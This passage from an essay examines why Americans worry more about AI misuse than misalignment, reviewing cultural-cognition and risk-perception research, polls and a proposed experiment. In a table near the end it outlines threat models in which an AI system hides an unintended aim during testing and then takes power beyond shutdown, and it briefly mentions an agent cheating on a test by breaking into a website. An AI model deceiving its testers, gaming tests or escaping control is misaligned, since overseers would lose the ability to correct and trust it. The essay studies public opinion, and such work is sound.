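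Campaigners could hardly arrange for every argument to come from the unexpected side, and trying could backfire. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered compulsory HPV vaccination, and he briefly looked like an unexpected ally who might calm the dispute. But the legislature overturned the order after it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign. Kahan and colleagues recommend the less contrived approach of letting people see supporters of varied values on both sides. The last row of the table comes closest to testing this. The gap there was smaller than with the expected speakers, but far from zero.

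### Knowledge and climate change

Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 Americans for a 2012 paper to test the common assumption that a dispute of this kind would fade if the public knew more science. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered questions on basic science, and solved short mathematical problems. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

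The two groups disagreed more among people who scored higher on science and mathematics. Higher scorers were slightly more worried among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less worried among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people who reason well are better at finding evidence for what their group believes and explaining away evidence against it.

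But these correlations are very small. A correlation of −0.12 means scientific knowledge accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in hierarchical individualists' worry. The survey is good evidence that knowledge doesn't close the gap over climate change, but much weaker evidence that knowledge widens it. It can't show that knowledge caused either group's views, because nobody assigned people to be more or less knowledgeable.

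### Reading about a remedy first

Kahan's group also tested whether changing the apparent meaning of a danger could make people assess evidence about it more similarly. For *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read the same scientific article, which reported that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought and that planned limits on emissions would not prevent catastrophe. They then rated how sound the study was. An earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, gives the details.

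Before that, each person read one of three news stories. In one, a scientific body responded to the study by demanding stricter limits on emissions. In another, the same body called for investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract climate change, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The third story was about who should pay for traffic lights. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to take the study more seriously after the geoengineering story, because it presented climate change as a problem for inventors to solve, while the emissions story presented industry as the culprit.

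Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about the study after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. Hierarchical individualists' ratings were 0.17 higher on the researchers' scale, and egalitarian communitarians' were 0.20 lower. Roughly half of the convergence therefore came from people who were inclined to believe the study but believed it a little less after the geoengineering story. An advocate who wants people to believe in the danger would not count that half as a success.

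The geoengineering story also did not reduce disagreement below its level after the story about traffic lights. In the American sample, the groups disagreed more after the story about emissions than after the one about traffic lights. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a disliked remedy can worsen a dispute than that a welcome one can ease it. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no traffic-light condition, since people nearly always hear about climate change together with some proposal. Disagreement over how serious climate change is did not differ significantly between the three stories.

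Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* rejects even the more modest result, arguing that the information given about geoengineering made the premise wrong. The researchers do present geoengineering inconsistently. Their abstract describes it as a supplement to cutting emissions, but in the news story the scientists call it a more effective alternative to stricter limits. Some readers may have been reacting to the welcome idea that they could keep burning oil.

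### What the theory implies for AI

Applying the theory to AI requires identifying whom people would blame for each danger and what they would have to restrict if they took it seriously.

The culprits in misuse are criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Hierarchical people generally want the police and the army to deal with them, and egalitarians have no loyalty to them. Even a strong individualist usually accepts that the state may punish someone who releases a pathogen. No large group in American life loses standing if misuse turns out to be a serious danger. But misuse is uncontroversial only as long as people focus on the attacker, because some remedies could cause disputes. Individualists would object, for example, to a proposal to monitor what people ask their chatbots.

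Misalignment has no attacker, so the likely target of blame is the company that built the system. A hierarchical individualist can hear the warning as an accusation that some of the country's most successful businessmen have made something they can't control. The remedy may be regulation of private firms, or a treaty that binds the United States along with everyone else. An egalitarian communitarian, who already suspects that companies put profit before safety, has good reason to find the same warning plausible. If worldview decides which dangers people believe, the two groups should disagree more about misalignment than about misuse, with hierarchical individualists the most doubtful about misalignment.

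Polls fit the general idea quite well. The theory implies that AI's effects on inequality and the environment should divide people most, and Democrats and Republicans do differ most on those subjects. But ordinary party loyalty would produce the same result, because both have been Democratic issues for decades.

Worldview may explain part of a gap between left and right, but it seems unlikely to explain most of why fewer people worry about autonomous AI than about humans using AI. If one large group resists the idea of misalignment, that could lower the national level of worry, but then nearly all the doubters should belong to that group. Yet most Democrats do not see a high risk of human extinction from AI. Not all Democrats are egalitarian communitarians, but this is still a lot of doubt among people whose values give them little reason for it.

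### The opposite prediction

One can just as easily derive the reverse from this view. In the vaccine study, hierarchical individualists were the more worried group. People with their values usually play down the risks of technology, but this vaccine seemed to condone sex outside marriage, and the government wanted to make it compulsory. Kahan illustrates the general point with the "Marlboro Man", the cowboy in the cigarette advertisements. The cowboy scoffs at the idea that his cattle are warming the planet, but he may be very worried about what happens to a community when people abandon their traditional roles.

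People who value hierarchy, and think that parents should direct children and officers should direct soldiers, may also fear a machine that stops taking orders, because it would take authority away from those who should have it. Individualists may fear a system that controls people's lives more thoroughly than any government could. Egalitarians may see talk of all-powerful AI as advertising by rich technologists who want to avoid discussing wages. On this reading, hierarchical individualists should be the ones who believe that misalignment is a danger.

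A third possibility is that people with different worldviews hardly disagree about a danger at all. Kahan and colleagues regard cultural conflict over risk as exceptional. They say most dangers, such as power lines, mobile phones and the side effects of antibiotics, never acquire the kind of meaning that divides people. Even similar vaccines can differ in this respect. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, compare the HPV vaccine with the hepatitis B vaccine, which was also proposed for all adolescents but aroused no such opposition. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that hepatitis B vaccination stayed above 90% nationally while state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

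So the theory is compatible with a gap in either direction or no gap. Kahan accepts that nobody can use it to predict what a society's factions will fight about without knowing the society's history. He doesn't consider this a weakness, because guns mean different things in England and America, and nobody should expect the same values to produce the same fears in both. That is a fair defence of the theory as a way of understanding existing disputes, but the theory is much less helpful for predicting how Americans will react to a warning about misalignment. If a prediction fails, a supporter can always defend the theory by saying that the forecaster misread what AI means to people.

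Kahan treats worldviews as fairly stable, but in polls since 2023 liberals have grown much more worried about AI ending humanity while conservatives have not. Stable values can't explain that by themselves, so what AI means to people must have changed, perhaps because they came to see it as the project of a Republican administration. This is plausible, but a similar explanation could be given after the fact for a change in either direction.

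Researchers could make the theory easier to disprove by first asking people whom a warning about misalignment blames and what obeying it would require. They could then predict who will believe the warning before asking who does. The nanotechnology experiment came fairly close to this standard, since there was no public dispute from which the researchers could copy their predictions. The vaccine study was an easier test because newspapers and pressure groups had already taken sides, though the researchers did state in advance which groups would see more risk.

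### Objections to the evidence

Critics can point out that worldview explains rather little of what people believe, so two Americans with identical worldviews could easily disagree about the vaccine. In the first part of the vaccine study, the two worldview scales accounted for 7% of the variation in people's scores. Adding whether someone had read the arguments raised this to 16%, and adding the polarising effect of the arguments raised it only to 17%. In the part with named experts, values and closeness to the experts together accounted for 7%.

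A supporter can reply that opinions are hard to predict from anything. Kahan reports that worldview predicted opinions about a range of risks better than education, income, personality and ideology did. A weak tendency among individuals can also produce a wide gap between group averages, which were more than 4 points apart on an 11-point scale for climate change. The reply is sound where the gap is that large, but it is less convincing for a new subject such as AI, where people's opinions are not yet firm and the gap may be closer to the 0.16 points that separated the groups on the vaccine before they had read anything.

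The scales may also inflate the connection. They include the statement that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. People who agree will tend to doubt dangers whose usual remedy is regulation, and calling their opinion a worldview may not explain anything further.

Outside the United States the results are weaker. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested the theory on 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel, and found that cultural cognition "weakly replicates", in the words of its subtitle. Kahan had expected his questions to work less well abroad. Douglas told him that they had an American feel, and he thinks researchers should write new ones for each country. Still, the geoengineering study used the same two scales in England and found the same divide, though a narrower one. The weaker results abroad probably count against the theory, because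 it is meant to explain how people in general think.

A more damaging failure concerns motivated numeracy, the idea that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively to protect their existing beliefs. Kahan and three colleagues reported in 2017 that highly numerate people were more prone to this when interpreting politically charged figures. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers fixed their methods before collecting data, did not reproduce the finding. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) did find that people's first reading of a numerical problem leaned towards their ideology, but the bias dropped significantly when they saw a simpler version.

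These results undermine the claim that clever and well-informed people are the most biased, which already had only small correlations behind it in the climate survey. They do not undermine the basic link between values and beliefs about risk. For AI, they give some reason to hope that a clear explanation of misalignment would not just give educated people better arguments for what they already believe.

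Researchers also disagree about whether telling the public what scientists agree on helps. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, takes cultural cognition to imply that such messages will drive people further apart, and writes that this prediction has largely failed. He is responding to Kahan's criticism of his own research, so he is not a neutral judge. But if he is right, people can learn that experts disagree with their group without automatically rejecting the experts.

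### Different beliefs, same evidence

In *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, the philosopher Alex Davies contrasts cultural cognition with a rival explanation. People on the left and right may simply start with different background beliefs, rather than be protecting anything. Given those beliefs, it may be rational for them to draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

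The study of who counts as an expert shows how this could work. Suppose two readers are both 80% sure that a professor is a genuine expert. Both assume that an expert is right nine times in ten and an impostor half the time. The first reader is 90% sure that buried nuclear waste is safe, and the second is 90% sure that it is dangerous. The professor then writes that the waste is dangerous.

For the first reader, the chance that an expert would write this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and the chance that an impostor would is 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the first reader's probability that the professor is an expert should now be 0.8 × 0.18 / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 59%. The same calculation for the second reader gives about 87%. The two readers now disagree about the professor's expertise, as Kahan's subjects did, even though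 both reasoned correctly and neither had a group to please.

Kahan's best answer is the nanotechnology experiment. Few participants had prior beliefs about nanotechnology, and the two groups responded alike until they read the information. This answer is incomplete because a person who knows nothing about nanotechnology can still believe that companies usually hide the hazards of their products, and that background belief would affect how they read a balanced account.

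The geoengineering experiment is harder to explain this way. Whether scientists recommend stricter limits or new machines has no bearing on whether a study of carbon dioxide is sound. The scientists who made the recommendation had no connection with those who did the study, so even a reader who took a call for stricter limits as a sign of activism had little reason to distrust the study. People's feelings about the remedy probably affected how they judged the evidence, at least a little. Both explanations may well be true of the same people.

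The rival explanation is plausible for AI because the two dangers require different background beliefs. Almost everyone already believes that criminals exist and will use whatever tools they can get. To believe in misalignment, a person must also accept that software can end up with aims nobody gave it, and that its makers might fail to notice or be unable to stop it. People can reasonably disagree about that without feeling that anyone has insulted their way of life. If liberals and conservatives alike thought that computers only follow instructions, both groups would dismiss the danger, and pollsters would find low belief in it with hardly any gap between them.

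## Whether worldview and ideology predict beliefs about AI

To test the worldview explanation on AI, researchers would have to measure people's values, ask them about misuse and misalignment separately, and check whether values predict beliefs about one danger better than the other. Most studies of politics and AI instead ask about AI in general, or about particular uses such as self-driving cars. They can still show whether worldview affects opinions about AI at all, which it must do to explain a disagreement about misalignment.

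### Values and attitudes to AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports how 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers answered versions of Kahan's questions in the spring of 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared. The technology workers were students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most already had jobs in computing, though only about 12% worked directly on AI.

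The survey covered four values. Two, individualism and egalitarianism, came from Kahan's scales. The others were risk aversion (a general dislike of taking chances) and techno-scepticism (a distrust of new technology and the people who make it). Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it. They answered these questions about AI in general and about its use in predicting crime, automating work, diagnosing disease, driving cars, recommending news and products, and controlling weapons.

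O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model. In this method, researchers choose in advance which variables might affect which others, and the model estimates how strong those effects would have to be to produce the pattern in the data. A good fit shows that the chosen effects are compatible with the data, but doesn't prove that they are the true causes, because a model with different or reversed effects may fit just as well.

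The table shows how much of the variation in each attitude the model accounted for, with and without the paths from the four values.

| Attitude | Full model | Without the values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| Support for using AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Support for careful management | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Support for government regulation | 20.1% | 8.4% |

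Values clearly helped predict who expected to benefit from AI and who wanted it governed. They added almost nothing to predictions of who supported using it, because people's expectations of benefit already predicted that support so well.

But these figures don't measure the effect of worldview alone, since risk aversion and techno-scepticism are not worldviews in Kahan's sense. One of the techno-scepticism questions was whether technology had become "dangerous and unmanageable". Agreeing with that is already close to fearing a loss of control, so it is unsurprising that people who agree are wary of AI.

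Techno-sceptics supported using AI less, and individualists supported it more, as they do most technologies. More surprisingly, egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more supportive. Egalitarians usually distrust new technology, and the worldview explanation of the dispute over misalignment depends on them distrusting AI companies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken hierarchies that egalitarians dislike.

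Support for AI governance depended more on individualism and political orientation than on expected benefit. Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, but they were also less supportive of government regulation.

The same values can predict opposite opinions about AI weapons. More egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of them, while more egalitarian technology workers were less supportive. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suspect that campaigns against such weapons had reached technologists but not the public. If so, egalitarian values led people to oppose the weapons only after they had heard the arguments against them.

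The survey didn't separate misuse from misalignment. For example, its description of self-driving cars mentioned that their AI systems might be "vulnerable to malfunctioning or being hacked", which combines an error and an attack. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also scored individualism and egalitarianism separately, so they didn't compare hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians as Kahan does. The study is decent evidence that values are connected with opinions about AI, but it doesn't show whether they matter more for misalignment than for misuse.

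### When conservatives were the more wary side

In five survey experiments, Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, also found that conservatives were more wary of AI. In the first, 400 users of Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs rated how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. People who were one standard deviation more socially conservative rated driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations riskier and medical AI 0.14 riskier. For AI in general the difference was only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

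These effects are small. Conservatism alone accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in people's comfort with AI. Sex made a more consistent difference, with women about 10 points less comfortable than men on a 0-to-100 scale.

In the second and third studies, the political difference appeared only for tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences. A conservative might be happy for an AI system to choose a film but not to drive a car. Castelo and Ward attribute this to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat, an explanation that competes with cultural cognition. If conservatives are quicker to see danger, they should worry more than liberals about both misuse and misalignment, whoever is to blame.

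The last two studies tested moral reframing, which means arguing for something in terms of the audience's own moral values. Castelo and Ward examined whether a reframed message could reduce conservatives' aversion to AI without directly trying to make AI seem less risky. Because the message was meant to win acceptance for a technology, any effect it had is a poor guide to how people respond to a warning.

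Participants in the first study had read that AI might put people out of work, and that it might "start to develop its own goals" and hurt humans. But Castelo and Ward asked only how risky it was to rely on AI, so they couldn't tell which of these worries influenced the answers. The question about AI in general was probably the closest to misalignment, and it was the one where conservatism made the least difference to perceived risk.

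Opinion has since moved on. Liberals are now the more worried side, and a fixed sensitivity to threat can't explain the change.

Castelo and Ward also thought that liberals might adopt AI faster and so gain more from it. *The Politics of AI*, which uses data from Gallup's panel of workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for education, and it reversed when they also controlled for occupation and industry. Republicans seem to use AI less at work mainly because of the jobs they do. Differences in education or work could also explain other apparent effects of ideology on attitudes to AI.

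Politics poorly predicted who was afraid of AI while the parties were still fairly close on the issue. In August 2024, Pew asked Americans about six harms from AI and their general outlook on it. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a statistical method to sort 5,255 respondents into four groups with similar answers. The most alarmed group, 29% of adults, tended to be "extremely concerned" about all six harms. The next group, 43%, tended to be "very concerned."

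Republicans' odds of being in the first group rather than the second were 20% higher than Democrats', with ideology held constant. But each of the four steps from very liberal to very conservative lowered the odds by 10%. Together, these effects gave a very conservative Republican odds about a fifth lower than those of a very liberal Democrat with the same background, a modest difference for people at opposite ends of American politics. Party, ideology, age, sex, race, income and the other background variables together improved the model's fit by only 2.5%.

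Two of the six harms in the survey, impersonation and the misuse of personal information, are forms of misuse, and nearly everyone in the most alarmed group was extremely concerned about both. These results agree with the common belief that misuse hardly divides people politically. None of the six harms resembled loss of control, so the survey does not show whether misalignment divides people more.

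Rafe and colleagues claim support for Douglas and Wildavsky's theory because people who were alarmed about AI also tended to worry more about speeding, drunk driving and phone use while driving. This is weak support at best, because the theory is about why people fear some dangers and dismiss others. People who worry about everything on a list may just be anxious, or may habitually tick the strongest answer. Rafe and colleagues didn't measure worldview, so they can't rule out these explanations.

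### Jobs and rules

Beliefs about AI's economic effects seem to follow party lines. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about these effects for a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, whose preprint was titled *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the questions covered prices, product quality and whether AI would assist or replace workers.

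*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four types of people: complementers, who think AI will make workers more capable; substituters, who think it will replace workers; skeptics, who doubt it will have the effects people predict; and uncertains. Their beliefs predicted how they voted and which policies they wanted. According to Borwein and colleagues, these beliefs were already polarising voters along existing partisan lines.

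Substituters were more likely to support both restrictions on immigration, which the right usually favors, and taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, which the left usually favors. The survey dates from November 2023, and the parties' views of AI have changed a good deal since. No dataset yet tracks these beliefs over time, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which describes Magistro's plan for four more surveys over 18 months.

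Job losses are a structural harm, not misuse or misalignment. The study adds evidence that structural harms divide people by party, but it provides no evidence on whether misalignment does.

Ideology predicted much less when researchers asked people to choose between sets of rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent chose nine times between two invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied each proposal's aim (people's safety or innovation), rule-makers (governments or technology firms) and reach (national or international), which let them isolate the effect of each feature.

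Putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. People who saw AI as a risk favoured safety more strongly, but people on the left and right made similar choices. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that the left would favour government rules more than the right, but found only a modest difference. Ideology did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation at all.

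This also partly tests worldview, because Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on the left or right by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which are similar to some of the subjects on Kahan's scales. If such values strongly shaped everything people thought about AI, they should have affected these choices.

But the results on ideology combine all seven countries, and Americans made up only 14% of the sample. A divide in the United States could disappear in the average, especially since "left" and "right" may mean different things in Brazil and China. The survey also had only one general question about whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, so the results can't separate views on misuse from views on misalignment.

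### Fear of uncontrollable AI in Germany

In June 2023, pollsters working for the German federal government telephoned 1,506 people, recorded their politics and asked whether they feared AI would become uncontrollable. About 70% agreed at least somewhat that they did, according to an analysis by Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), *Understanding support for AI regulation*.

Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model of which survey answers help to predict others. Voting intention accounted for 13.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI, which an estimated 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted. It accounted for no detectable variation (0.0%) in fear of uncontrollable AI. Whether people expected AI to make everyday life easier predicted that fear far better. Among those who strongly disagreed that it would, 64% were strongly afraid of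 uncontrollable AI, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed.

A weak connection between politics and fear could exist despite the 0.0%, because the method drops links that don't improve the map enough to justify the added complexity.

Respondents who called AI a risk, or both a risk and an opportunity, also explained why in their own words. Cremaschi and colleagues grouped the explanations into five themes, including one for loss of control and one for misuse and inadequate regulation. Voting intention had no direct link to either theme. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to comparing how political views relate to concern about each danger.

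The comparison is still rough, because people who don't mention a danger unprompted may believe in it anyway, and complaining about weak regulation is not the same as fearing criminals. In the United States, too, left and right had similar views on extinction in mid-2023, so the German result may also be out of date. Cremaschi and colleagues had data on voting intentions, not worldviews, so hierarchical and egalitarian voters within the same camp could have disagreed sharply without affecting the result.

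### An experiment that would settle it

The worldview explanation depends on whom people blame, but misuse and misalignment differ in many other ways. An experiment to test this explanation would have to vary the danger and the culprit independently.

Researchers could write four short news stories about the same disaster, in which an American region loses its electricity and 200 people die.

| Danger | An American company is responsible | A hostile government is responsible |
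|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Executives use an AI system to divert the region's power to their own data centres | Army officers use an AI system to divert the region's power |
| Misalignment | The company's AI system, pursuing an aim nobody gave it, diverts the power to itself | The army's AI system, pursuing an aim nobody gave it, diverts the power to itself |

Each participant would read one randomly chosen story. The stories should be equally long and detailed, and should not quote experts or propose remedies, since either could change what people believe. Participants would then answer separate questions about how likely such an event is, how serious it would be and how much it worries them.

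If worldview is the explanation, hierarchical individualists should be more doubtful than egalitarian communitarians about both stories that blame the company, and the two groups should differ little on both stories that blame the foreign government. If the gap instead appears for both misalignment stories, wherever the system was built, blame is not its cause. If both groups doubt the misalignment stories equally, worldview can't explain why fewer people believe in misalignment than in misuse.

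The researchers should measure worldviews with Kahan's full scales several weeks before asking about AI, so that questions about equality and government don't influence the answers. Before the main study, they should also ask a separate group whom each story presents as at fault, and publish their predictions, so that nobody can explain away a failed prediction afterwards.

Davies's rival explanation is that people start with different background beliefs. Testing it would require adding a question to the earlier survey about whether software can end up with aims that nobody gave it. If the gap over misalignment disappeared among people who gave the same answer, background beliefs would probably explain it better than blame does.

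Such an experiment would need a large sample. Suppose about half of participants think the event likely, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap between worldviews that is 10 points wider when the company is responsible. By the usual standard of statistical significance, they would need roughly 780 people for each combination of worldview and culprit, or about 3,100 in all. If half the population holds one of the two worldviews, the researchers would have to recruit over 6,000 people, about as many as Borwein and colleagues did. They would also have to repeat the experiment every year or two, because opinion has shifted so much since 2023.

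Even then, the experiment would probably understate the doubt that comes from being unable to picture an AI system with its own aims. Many people outside the experiment may doubt the danger for this reason, but everyone who read a misalignment story would have been given such a picture.

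## The view that misuse is easier to imagine

More people may accept misuse as a danger than misalignment because misuse is easier to picture. People have heard of terrorists and fraudsters but have never lived through a machine taking power. Liberals and conservatives share this lack of experience, so the explanation doesn't depend on political differences. It draws on decades of research into how ordinary people judge risks, though some of that research suggests the opposite.

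### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues wanted to know why people fear some technologies more than others that kill far more people, so they asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and how well a careful person could avoid it. The nine ratings mostly reflected two dimensions, which Slovic later discussed in *Perception of risk* (1987). One is dread, which is high for risks that people can't control, that kill many at once and cause gut-level fear. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for risks that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood.

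*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans and found the same two dimensions. People ranked the risks in much the same order as in 1978, but dread had become more important. The table shows four of the 30 items. Participants rated risk by giving the least risky item a 10 and scoring the others relative to it. The other ratings run from 1 to 7.

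| Item | Perceived risk | Dread | Controllable | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Smoking | 56 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Participants thought food colouring was the risk least understood by the people exposed to it, yet it was among the risks they feared least. Unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't frighten people. Participants rated nuclear power highest of all 30 items on dread and lowest on control.

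Misalignment would probably score high on both of Slovic's dimensions. It threatens everyone at once, nobody chooses to be exposed to it, and loss of control is the outcome people fear. Based on those dimensions alone, the public should find misalignment at least as frightening as misuse.

But the participants in these studies rated technologies that everyone knew could kill, so they never had to decide whether, for example, a nuclear accident was possible. Dread may affect how bad a danger seems to people who already accept that it exists, while something else affects whether they accept it.

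### What comes to mind

The explanation may be the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. For instance, most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because it is much easier to think of words by their first letter.

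News can have the same effect. Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their data in August 2013, a few weeks after an airliner crash in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida. On a seven-point scale, their participants rated handguns and private aviation about 2 points closer to "kills large numbers of people at once" than the 1978 participants had. Fox-Glassman and Weber think availability may be partly responsible. But their participants were a different kind of group from the League's members, so the comparison is only suggestive.

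Open-ended questions better show what people have in mind about AI, because the pollster doesn't supply the answers. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans to say in their own words how AI was unsafe, then sorted each response by its main concern. The most common was errors and misinformation, at 21%. Malicious use accounted for 14%, and deepfakes and identity fraud for another 8%. Only 8% mainly feared that AI would become autonomous, which Civiqs labelled the "Terminator scenario".

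Misuse led misalignment by nearly three to one when people had to think of a danger themselves, but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's forced choice, where the pollster named both. This is consistent with many people not thinking of misalignment unprompted but finding it credible when someone mentions it. However, the surveys were a year apart and the Hugging Face break-in happened between them, so part of the difference could be a real change in opinion.

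The label "Terminator scenario" also points to a difficulty for this view, which is that millions of people can picture a machine turning on its makers because they have seen it in films. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such films help audiences understand the danger but leave them thinking it belongs with superhero villains. If so, people can picture misalignment but lack a believable example of it. Advocates have begun to use real examples, and Engagious included the Hugging Face break-in in the messages it tested on focus groups in 2026.

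### Harm with a human culprit

Misuse also has a culprit, which may make it easier to believe in. People know greed and revenge from ordinary life, so they don't need to be told why a fraudster would want their savings. They can also reasonably think that a disaster depends less on coincidence when someone is trying to cause it. An accident may need several things to go wrong at once, but an attacker can keep trying until something works.

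The evidence that a culprit alone makes people more afraid is weaker. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated handguns as riskier than smoking, although smoking kills over ten times as many Americans as guns do. They may have been reacting to the thought of a murderer, but most American gun deaths are suicides, and handguns differ from cigarettes in other ways, such as killing at once instead of after decades. None of the study's nine scales measured whether anyone intended the harm, so it can't separate the effect of a culprit from the effects of these other differences.

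Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* ranks the 16 concerns in Clearer Thinking's survey of 403 Americans. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which usually involve people with bad intentions. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at everything, came thirteenth. But the top three are also things that already happen, and job loss, which doesn't require bad intentions, came fourth, so familiarity may explain the ranking just as well as bad intentions do.

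The left and right may disagree even when they blame people rather than AI. One person in the Civiqs survey called the technology benign and blamed "humans with bad intentions". Another was not afraid of AI but was very afraid of "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it". Many Americans would defend those capitalists, though hardly anyone defends people with bad intentions.

### Counting the unfamiliar steps

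The two threat models described at the start, a terrorist with a chatbot and Ajeya Cotra's account of a system that seizes power, each have about five steps.

| Step | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A group wants to kill many people (familiar) | A company trains a powerful AI system (familiar) |
| 2 | The group gets past a chatbot's safeguards (familiar) | Training leaves the system with an aim nobody intended (unfamiliar) |
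| 3 | The chatbot gives instructions that let amateurs make a pathogen (unfamiliar) | The system hides this aim while people test it (unfamiliar) |
| 4 | The group makes the pathogen (familiar) | People put the system in charge of important work (familiar) |
| 5 | The group releases it in a city (familiar) | The system takes power, and people can't switch it off (unfamiliar) |

The misuse story has four familiar steps and one unfamiliar step, while the misalignment story has two familiar steps and three unfamiliar ones. Suppose a listener thinks each familiar step is 90% likely and each unfamiliar step is 50% likely, given that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the misuse story is then 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 33%, and that of the misalignment story is 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%. The listener can reach these numbers without any prejudice against misalignment, just by being unsure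 about three steps instead of one. If someone persuaded this listener that each unfamiliar step in the misalignment story was 80% likely, its probability would rise to about 41%.

Few people do this arithmetic, and a detailed story can even seem likelier than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. The count also depends on how one divides the story. A biologist might split "makes the pathogen" into half a dozen difficult laboratory tasks and be more doubtful about misuse than the table suggests.

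Some misalignment stories are also easy to imagine, such as one in which an AI agent cheats on a test by breaking into a website. A misuse story in which a general uses thousands of AI agents to stage a coup without soldiers is harder to imagine, because it has several unfamiliar premises. If ease of imagining is what matters, people should find the cheating agent more believable than the coup. A researcher could test this cheaply by writing easy and hard stories about each danger.

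### How voters and AI researchers rated 18 risks

Surveys that ask separately about likelihood and damage can show whether people think misalignment is unlikely or think it would do little harm. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. Respondents used separate sliders to rate each risk's likelihood within a decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and its impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

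Voters and experts both considered existential risks (extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an oppressive government run by AI) much less likely than other risks but much more damaging. This fits the idea that how much people dread a risk is separate from how believable they find it.

Voters rated nearly every risk higher than experts did. They also rated misuse as more damaging and slightly more likely, relative to the other risks, than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether experts were complacent or voters were reacting to an emotive subject such as terrorism.

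The wording of the questions made misuse easier to picture. One misuse question described terrorists using AI to create a biological or chemical weapon and then using it on a large number of civilians. The question about extinction was only how likely AI was to lead to it.

But the lower figures for existential risks don't show a failure of imagination, because the events also differ in size. A single terrorist attack anywhere in the world would count for the first question, while the second requires everyone to die. People who could imagine both equally well would probably still rate the attack as more likely. A fair comparison would use equally severe events, such as a pathogen that kills a million people and a misaligned system that does the same.

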